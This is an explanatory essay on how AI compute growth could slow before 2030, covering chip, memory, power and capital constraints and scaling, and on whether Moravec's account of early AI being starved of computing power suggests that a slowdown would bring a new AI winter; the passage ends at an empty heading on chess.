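# What the history of AI winters says about a slowdown in compute growth

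## What compute growth is and what a slowdown could mean

Since about 2010, artificial intelligence has improved quickly, and the computing power that developers use to train and run their models has grown very fast. That growth could slow in the late 2020s if chips stop getting cheaper, investment falls or electricity runs short. Some people expect a slowdown to bring another "AI winter", a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. Others expect slower progress, mainly from better methods, and still others think AI would keep improving for years on the chips that companies have already installed.

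### Compute and where it goes

Compute is the amount of calculation used to develop or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Analysts often measure a data centre's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

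Training compute produces the model. A developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, images or other data (pre-training), which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and then refines it for particular kinds of work (post-training). Inference compute runs the finished model each time someone uses it. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need much more inference compute per question than earlier models did.

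Experiment compute gets less attention, though it accounts for a large part of the spending. Developers use it to test research ideas, mostly in trial runs that never lead to a product. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that only about 10 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final runs of models it released. They put the share at about 23 per cent for MiniMax and about 12 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The remainder also covers other uses, such as generating artificial training data, so it is an upper limit on experiment spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

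Whether compute appears to be growing can depend on which kind is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's annual spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

Developers keep buying compute because models trained with more of it have turned out better. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's prediction error falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale, a pattern now known as a scaling law (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026). The error falls as a power of compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the exponent at about −0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts the error by roughly 11 per cent. No theorem guarantees that this will continue,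 and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local fit whose slope differs between experimental settings.

Equal gains require multiplying compute by the same factor each time, so a developer who adds the same number of chips every year gains less each year. A lower growth rate could therefore slow the improvement that comes from compute, even while total compute keeps rising.

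### Money times price-performance

How much compute a project gets depends on two things:

compute per project = money spent per project × price-performance

Price-performance is how much computing speed a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Converting speed to total FLOP also requires knowing how long the chips run. Denain and Wu multiply a chip's peak speed by the fraction of that speed that real jobs reach and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, then divide by the hourly rental price. With values from within their ranges (a quarter of peak speed, $2 an hour), the H800, a relative of the H100, delivers about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. A budget of $100 million then buys about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

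Price-performance rises when chips get faster, engineers keep them busier, or rental gets cheaper. An electricity shortage can lower it by making each chip-hour more expensive. The shortage can also leave developers with money for chips but no power to run them, in which case it reduces the spending factor instead.

Some invented numbers show how the two factors combine. Suppose that a project spends $100 million this year and that $1 million buys one unit of compute, so the project has 100 units. Suppose also that compute has been tripling every year. Next year could go in any of these ways:

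| What happens | Budget | Units per $1 million | Compute | Compared with this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors keep rising | $200 million | 1.5 | 300 | Growth as before |
| Spending stalls | $100 million | 1.5 | 150 | Slower growth |
| Price-performance stalls | $200 million | 1 | 200 | Slower growth |
| Both stall | $100 million | 1 | 100 | Flat |
| Spending falls as fast as price-performance rises | $67 million | 1.5 | 100 | Flat |
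| Price-performance falls as fast as spending rises | $200 million | 0.5 | 100 | Flat |
| Spending halves | $50 million | 1.5 | 75 | Fall |

When one factor stalls, compute keeps growing at the pace of the other. It stops growing only if both factors stall, or if one falls as fast as the other rises. Using the same arithmetic, *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) calculates that if funding stopped increasing, the growth of the largest training systems would drop from about 3.55 times a year to the 1.4 times a year that comes from better price-performance.

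The words "per project" also matter. If a government doubles its AI budget and the number of projects doubles too, each project has the same money as before.

The identity is true by definition, but its two factors, spending and price-performance, affect each other. One reader who replied to Nesov expected Nvidia's profit margins mostly to disappear by 2030, which would cut the cost of data centres that use its chips by 30 to 60 per cent. Lower margins would partly offset the effect of a spending slump on compute growth, but only once. Another reader worried that if chip sales level off, chipmakers' research budgets will too, and price-performance may stop improving as a result. Nesov replied that 1.4 times a year was a starting point to adjust from, and that he was not claiming confidence in it.

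### Slower growth, a flat level and a fall

A compute slowdown is a fall in the *growth rate* of compute, though people often talk about it as if computing power were about to shrink. The earlier project with 100 units would have 2,700 after three more years of tripling annually. If growth slows to 1.5 times a year, it would have about 338, which is more than three times what it started with but an eighth of what it would have had under the old trend. If compute stays flat, it would still have 100, and if compute falls by a quarter each year, it would have 42. Researchers could still run experiments that were impossible three years earlier if growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, but they would have to give up once-routine work if compute fell by a quarter each year.

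Growth in one measure of compute has already slowed. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Progress in model capabilities did not slow with it. On Epoch's index, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This is weak evidence about the effects of a real compute slowdown, though, because the compute used to train the leading language models kept growing about fivefold a year.

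Sales are also a flow, whereas developers work with the stock of chips they have built up. If a company buys 1,000 chips every year, its purchases are flat, but its stock grows by 1,000 a year until old chips start to fail or cost more to run than they are worth. The stock could keep growing even if purchases fell. Purchases also respond late, because adding computing capacity takes years. Construction alone takes about two years for a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, according to Epoch, so capacity ordered before a slump keeps arriving during it.

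### Better algorithms and the time horizon

Compute is only one source of progress. Another is algorithmic progress, which means better methods that let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that it has cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. One of their examples is GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, probably with a smaller training run.

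Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If physical compute quadruples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. If physical compute then stops growing and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute still triples every year.

Much of the dispute is about whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI capability. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. If the work of human or AI researchers matters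 more than the number of experiments, a compute slowdown would slow AI progress less.

Saying that capability grows at half its former rate requires a measure of capability. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR, introduced this measure and found that the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

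METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR times professionals on most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the human time for the rest. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. The AI itself usually works several times faster than the person. Its chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

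Problems with the measure could make a slowdown hard to detect. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A change in the doubling time could therefore result from flaws in the measure as well as from a change in the models' progress.

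### The two AI winters

Historians of the field usually count two AI winters. The first ran from about 1974 to 1980, and the second from around 1987 to the early or mid-1990s, or to 2000 in some accounts. The term "AI winter" dates from a panel discussion at a 1984 conference.

One explanation, which we can call the compute-starvation account, is that early AI failed mainly because researchers had too little computing power. If so, the AI winters are directly relevant to what happens when compute runs short. But they may be the wrong reference class, or set of past cases to use as a guide. AI today may have more in common with railways, electricity or the internet, which economists call general-purpose technologies because most of the economy came to use them.

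### Three predictions and their signs

In the new winter prediction, compute growth slows, new models fail to impress, investors and governments withdraw funding, and researchers leave, which makes the next models worse still. The plateau prediction is milder, with progress continuing more slowly, mainly through better algorithms. Bengio and colleagues describe how this could happen: AI investments fail to earn enough revenue, companies cut back sharply on scaling, and further gains have to come more from algorithms. The third prediction is that the chips already installed or on order would let developers keep up close to the old pace for years, by running more experiments, training for longer or giving models more inference compute.

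| | New AI winter | Plateau | Continued progress on built capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Falls sharply and stays low for years | Levels off or grows slowly | Falls for new construction; holds up for research and for running existing chips |
| Research employment | Shrinks; people leave the field and few enter | Roughly steady, with more people working on efficiency | Steady or growing |
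| Model capability | Few notable advances | Keeps rising, clearly more slowly; the time horizon takes much longer to double | Keeps rising at close to the earlier rate |
| Use | Stagnates or declines as customers drop products | Grows, mostly because existing abilities get cheaper and spread | Grows quickly, with new abilities opening new uses |

Falling research funding and employment distinguish a winter from both a plateau and continued progress. A plateau differs from continued progress in whether capability keeps improving. Use is a poor way to tell those two apart because it would probably grow in both. A crash in technology shares does not indicate a winter unless research funding and jobs also fall.

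Capability alone is not enough to identify a winter. Bengio and colleagues reproduce four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The historical parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Airlines went on buying jets and ever more people flew in them, so aviation had nothing like a winter. The scenario in which progress slows matches the plateau fairly well. The one in which it continues matches the third prediction only in its results, because the OECD assumes that compute keeps growing. The accelerating scenario, in which AI systems contribute more and more to AI research, matches none of the three predictions, though it could in principle happen on a fixed stock of chips if research labour matters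 enough.

The signs will be hard to read at first. The reader who expected Nvidia's margins to shrink also guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until about 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use new compute. That is one person's estimate, and the same reader had low confidence in a related guess about a complete halt to new compute and hiring. But if the lag is anything like that long, a strong model released in 2030 would be as consistent with a plateau as with continued progress, and observers could distinguish the two only by looking at models released a few years later.

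## How compute growth could slow before 2030

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, while the computing power of new AI chips is growing 2.5-fold. Its 90 per cent confidence interval for the training figure is 4 to 6 times, and it has had little data on the leading companies' closed models since early 2025. Even so, the gap between the two growth rates is too wide to be measurement error, and it has to close eventually. Forecasters have wrongly announced limits on compute before, so the details of each limit matter.

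### How training runs outgrew the chip supply

The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Training compute has grown faster than chip sales because developers have trained for longer and used a larger share of the world's chips, but they cannot keep increasing either for long.

Training runs for frontier language models have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. For a given release date, a developer can start early with today's chips and methods or wait for better ones. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that starts d years before release yields effective compute proportional to d × e^(−gd), which is highest when d = 1/g. Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient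 each year and that hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.35, which makes g about 1.4 and the best length about 8.6 months.

If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch's 90 per cent interval is August 2025 to September 2029. After that, unless developers add chips faster, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). The best length depends on the pace of research, however. If algorithms became only twice as efficient each year, developers would gain less by waiting, and the best length would rise to about 12 months.

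The other source of extra growth is a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If the two companies start from 20 per cent and keep quadrupling while the world triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five.

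AI companies have even less room to increase their share of compute if their rivals grow too. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of 12 to 16 million then in operation. The five could therefore double their combined share once, or perhaps slightly more, before they had all the compute in operation.

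A developer can also move its own chips from experiments and customers to final training runs. Since final runs take a small part of the budget, this could keep the 5-fold trend going for a year or two, but the developer would do less research and earn less revenue.

### What happens if spending stops growing

With the chip market fully absorbed, the growth of a developer's compute is limited by spending on new chips and by how fast chips get cheaper. Nesov's calculation in *Slowdown After 2028* shows how much of the recent growth came from spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Leading systems in 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and ran at 10^20 FLOP per second. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about 1.1 × 10^21 in 2026. Speed would then have grown roughly 160 times in four years,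 or 3.55 times a year. This nearly matches the 3.6 above, because Nesov counts the speed of the machines and leaves out the length of the runs.

The cost also rose, from $4–5 billion for a 2024 system to $22–28 billion for a 2026 one. At that pace, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov thought borderline plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thought investors would probably not pay unless AI had become much more capable by then. The 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as GPT-4's. If spending per system then stopped growing, only price-performance would improve, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Another 2,000-fold rise would take about 22 years (ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4), until 2050, compared with six years for the first.

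Epoch AI now estimates that price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, which shortens the wait from 22 years to about 19. The 90 per cent interval runs from 1.36, which gives a wait of 25 years, to 1.66, which gives 15.

The estimate of 1.49 is a weak basis for a forecast that long. Epoch divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and the series covers only twelve quarters. Until mid-2024 this ratio rose by just 6 per cent a year, because buyers spent most of their money on H100s, whose prices barely changed. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. A trend fitted to one period of slow growth and one jump depends heavily on where the series starts and ends.

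A reader who replied to Nesov got a faster long-run rate by starting from factories instead of budgets. The reader calculated training compute from computing power per square millimetre of chip, the area of AI chips the world produces, the share of them in one training system, and the running time. For the next few years, the reader assumed that the first three would grow 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 times a year, which multiply to about 3.4, close to Nesov's 3.55. Once AI companies have used up the spare capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips, output can grow only as fast as new factories open. The reader guessed that production would then grow 1.3 times a year and the chips themselves would improve 1.2 times a year, for combined growth of 1.56 times a year.

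Profit margins explain part of the difference, since suppliers would have to cut prices in a slump. Nesov answered that avoidable margins are at most about 60 per cent of a system's cost, so removing them would shorten the 22 years by only 2.8. But Nesov also conceded that budgets might not stay frozen. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and a quarter of a century later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. Some growth in spending, perhaps 1.1 times a year on average, is therefore reasonable even after a bust. The two ended up with estimates of compute growth near 1.55 times a year, which would complete the second 2,000-fold rise by about 2045. Nesov predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s" before investment recovered from a lower base.

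All of this assumes that AI does not become valuable enough to keep spending climbing. So far, compute has exceeded Nesov's forecast. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, while Nesov expected about 1.1 million for the leading 2026 system.

### Longer waits between expansions

Growth could also slow while investors are still willing to pay. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the lead time between deciding to add computing capacity and having it in use gets longer as projects get bigger. Investors unsure of the returns would rather expand tenfold and check the results than expand a thousandfold at once. Each round of expansion takes longer than the last, because larger expansions require slower kinds of construction.

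| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

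Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. OpenAI then had compute worth over $15 billion, growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. On that trend it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch moved the date to about 2035 to account for the longer lead times. Epoch also said the effect might be smaller, perhaps four extra months for each tenfold increase. xAI had built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money.

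Spending growth sped up in 2026. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Growth of 2.2 times would have meant about $35 billion. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Higher prices account for part of the increase, but outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity for each company by the end of 2026 imply that their physical compute will also roughly quadruple in a year.

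Investors were already seeing returns from existing data centres before the new ones were finished. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, roughly five times the rate of five months earlier. The companies could also rent data centres that others had already built. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

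The construction estimates in the table have so far been more accurate than the spending forecast. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, which is at the short end of Epoch's range, and some projects have sped up. In 2025 Epoch cited Meta's Hyperion campus as due in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The longest delays in the table are for new chip factories. Those estimates have not yet been tested, but shortages of chip components suggest that they will be.

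Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow compute growth. Governments or developers could also slow it deliberately, for instance by agreeing to limit the largest training runs.

### Chips, memory and the price of renting them

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the scarcest input changes from year to year. In late 2024 it was advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. TSMC expanded its packaging lines during 2025, and memory then ran short. The three companies that make it, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, are effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.

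Memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025. The supply of processors may be the next constraint. The four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, and could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. Outbidding them becomes harder as the designers' share grows and as Nvidia moves to a newer manufacturing process for Rubin, its next generation of chips.

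Rental prices show how tight supply has become. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although analysts had expected it to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Contract prices for ordinary memory had risen four- or fivefold in a year. Server makers raised their prices by more than their component costs had risen, and some operators delayed or dropped new installations. SemiAnalysis arranges some chip rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market, but later figures from elsewhere are consistent with its account. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October an index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median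 advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 prices were still rising in the last week of November.

The indices are not strictly comparable, but taken at face value they mean that a dollar spent renting an H100 bought almost 40 per cent less computing in October 2026 than a year earlier. The improvement of 1.49 times a year applies to the purchase price of chips up to the end of 2025, and companies that rent chips may have seen no improvement since then.

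It is unclear whether the shortage has slowed the growth of compute. Epoch AI sees some signs that chip sales have decelerated further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. Supply can still jump, as it did when Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Counting FLOP also misses some of the improvement, because the capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory, grew 4.6 times in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

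High prices also suggest what kind of slowdown to expect, because they mean that customers want more compute than the industry can make. A slowdown that began with this shortage would leave chipmakers and cloud companies with strong revenue and good reason to expand, unlike the start of an AI winter.

### Electricity

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 per cent a year, so the record for computing capacity at a single site should grow about 3.2 times a year. This is close to the growth Epoch AI finds, which is 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months.

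Electricity has therefore not stopped the largest projects so far, although opinions about it differ, even within Epoch AI. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* called power "a key constraint", while Epoch argued in its newsletter in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Both can be true if the difficulty is getting power to a particular place by a particular date. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. A site that already has permits and a large grid connection is worth far more to a developer than an empty field, which is partly why Anthropic has spread one of its expansions over five sites with several owners. Developers could also get round a local shortage by training across distant sites. In one study, Epoch sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart,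 though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

Planned data centre capacity is much larger than what has been built. Stargate, the $500 billion programme to build data centres for OpenAI, had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026 and was due to pass 9 gigawatts by 2029. A war or a fuel crisis could also delay construction. Epoch thought in April that a long disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz could slow the expansion of data centres but probably would not derail it.

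If the electricity supply stopped growing, owners could still replace old chips with more efficient ones. At the present rate of improvement, that would let computing power grow by a factor of up to 1.4 a year, as long as there was enough money for new chips.

### Capital

Money looks like the hardest limit to avoid before 2030. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that their capital expenditure, or spending on buildings and equipment, has been growing about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations has been growing 23 per cent. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Only an economic transformation could pay for four more years of 70 per cent growth, which would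 take the spending to about $6.5 trillion in 2030, or around 6 per cent of what the world now produces in a year.

On Epoch's trend lines, the five companies' combined capital expenditure overtakes their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, which turns their combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) negative. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Amazon's free cash flow had already fallen to $1.2 billion over the twelve months to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier. Oracle's free cash flow was already negative on Epoch's trend lines.

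A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, and these companies can borrow. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* notes that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. This funding makes further growth depend on the confidence of outside investors.

That confidence was strong in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75 per cent interest. The other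 $4.5 billion, which is unprotected and repaid last, pays 8.5 per cent. Google made a similar promise for the data centres. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

"Immediate" matters here because the guarantees come from companies that earn money from the same expansion. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose sales and have to pay Anthropic's lenders at the same time. The exposure could grow much larger, since Broadcom and the lenders hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of AI capacity this way by 2028. FactSet (2026) reported in July that the hyperscalers are also relying more on debt, share sales and large leases.

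Financial analysts already expect the spending to level off. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays at $1.1–1.2 trillion until 2030, much like Nesov's frozen budget. A rough estimate of the effect on compute assumes that price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, that chips take a constant share of the spending, that purchases grew by a factor of 2.5 a year until 2026, and that no chips are retired.

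| Year | Forecast spending | Computing power bought, relative to the year before | Installed computing power, relative to the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.11× | 2.27× |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.63× | 1.91× |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.37× | 1.65× |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.63× | 1.64× |

The installed total would still grow about 12-fold in four years, compared with 39-fold if it grew 2.5 times a year. Analysts' forecasts may be too low, since their consensus for 2026 spending rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. But they would have to be too low by a similar margin every year for the old trend to continue to 2030.

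Compute growth is therefore very likely to slow before 2030, unless AI begins to speed up the whole economy. A fall in compute would take much more. Chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year, so spending would have to fall by about a third in a year before the industry added less computing power than it did the year before, and even then the installed total could keep rising. A financial crisis could cut spending that much. Shortages of memory or electricity would more plausibly limit growth to what factories and grids can deliver, while customers still queued for chips.

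## Moravec's argument that early AI was starved of computing power

If a shortage of compute once held AI back for decades, a new shortage might do so again. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case that a shortage did hold AI back. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on the Cart, a wheeled robot that steered by television pictures. In 1980 it still needed five hours to cover 30 metres, he recalled in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). His supervisor, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins, according to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

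### Comparing computers with brains

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, tried to measure the shortage of computing power. The PDP-10, the standard computer in big AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as a filter that brings out edges, to a million-pixel picture. Moravec guessed from the thickness of the visual cortex that the brain applies about a thousand such operations to each of ten pictures a second. Matching that rate of 10,000 operations a second, at 160 seconds each, would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a computer can skip parts of a picture. A separate estimate, based on how fast neurons switch on and off, put the whole brain at about a million PDP-10s.

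Moravec thought that the shortage of computing power had misdirected the field. Researchers spent their time looking for methods that their machines could run, often with no evidence that such methods existed. His argument concerns what is now called experiment compute, because faster machines would have let researchers try rival schemes and keep whatever worked. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing AI researchers to aircraft designers, who refined their wings after engines were strong enough to lift bad ones.

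*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the later and better-known estimate, which starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement in a million small regions of an image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

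The last step is the weakest, because the rest of the brain may not work like a retina. Moravec's own estimates for the brain rose from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14, or 100 million MIPS, in the 1990s. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg gave figures that imply anything from 1 million MIPS, scaling by the number of neurons, to 10 billion MIPS, counting signals between groups of neurons in the cortex. Computers that double in power every year would need about 13 years to get from the bottom of that range to the top. But even the bottom is a million times more than 1 MIPS, so Moravec's claim that early computers fell far short of a brain holds across the whole range.

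The brain's computing power may not show how much an AI needs. Scott Alexander, in a passage on the wiki page *Hans Moravec*, reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody concludes an AI must run on 20 watts because the brain does. Alexander also cites an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that a human-level program would need about 10^16 FLOP per second to run but around 10^33 FLOP to train. Training would therefore take as much computation as running the finished program for about three billion years. Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, which would be far too little if Cotra's estimate is even roughly right.

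### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec claimed that a lack of money kept AI programs running at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. *Power and Presence* (1998), a preview of a book chapter, gives round figures for the machines that AI researchers could afford, and the 1998 paper describes typical models and their speeds.

| Period | Price of the machine | Typical machine | Speed |
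|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | Supercomputers of the day | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | PDP-10 | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | VAX | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | Sun-3 workstation | About 1 MIPS |

The price of a machine fell a thousandfold in a little over twenty years, or by about 27 per cent a year, while a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing each year. The computing power of a machine therefore stayed about the same. Moravec's figures are not fully consistent (in the 1998 paper he gives the price of 1960s machines as "a few million dollars"), but an error of that size hardly changes the annual rate.

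Budgets were only part of the cause. The number of research groups also grew, and in the caption to *The big freeze* (1998), a chart of these figures, Moravec wrote that this dilution had absorbed the gains from better computers. The field was therefore using more compute, spread over more machines. Individual researchers probably had more as well. Moravec estimated in 1976 that sharing a PDP-10 left each user with about a tenth of it, whereas by the late 1980s many researchers had a workstation to themselves. But the speed of each machine stayed flat, and so did the size of the largest program that anyone could run in a reasonable time.

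After 1990, machine prices stopped falling and the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Computers began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles cross-country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

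The timing fits Moravec's account, but one long stall followed by one recovery cannot prove it, because other things also changed in the 1990s. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from 1992, used about 115 MIPS, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. Moravec answers that learning only became worthwhile at around 100 MIPS, when programs had too many settings for anyone to adjust by hand. That is plausible, but dates alone cannot separate the effect of the hardware from that of the recordings.

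AI's weak results were a cause of its move to small computers at least as clearly as they were a consequence. By Moravec's own account, the first reasoning and translation programs ran on the largest computers of the day, and sponsors moved AI to cheaper machines after those programs disappointed them.

### Chess as the exception

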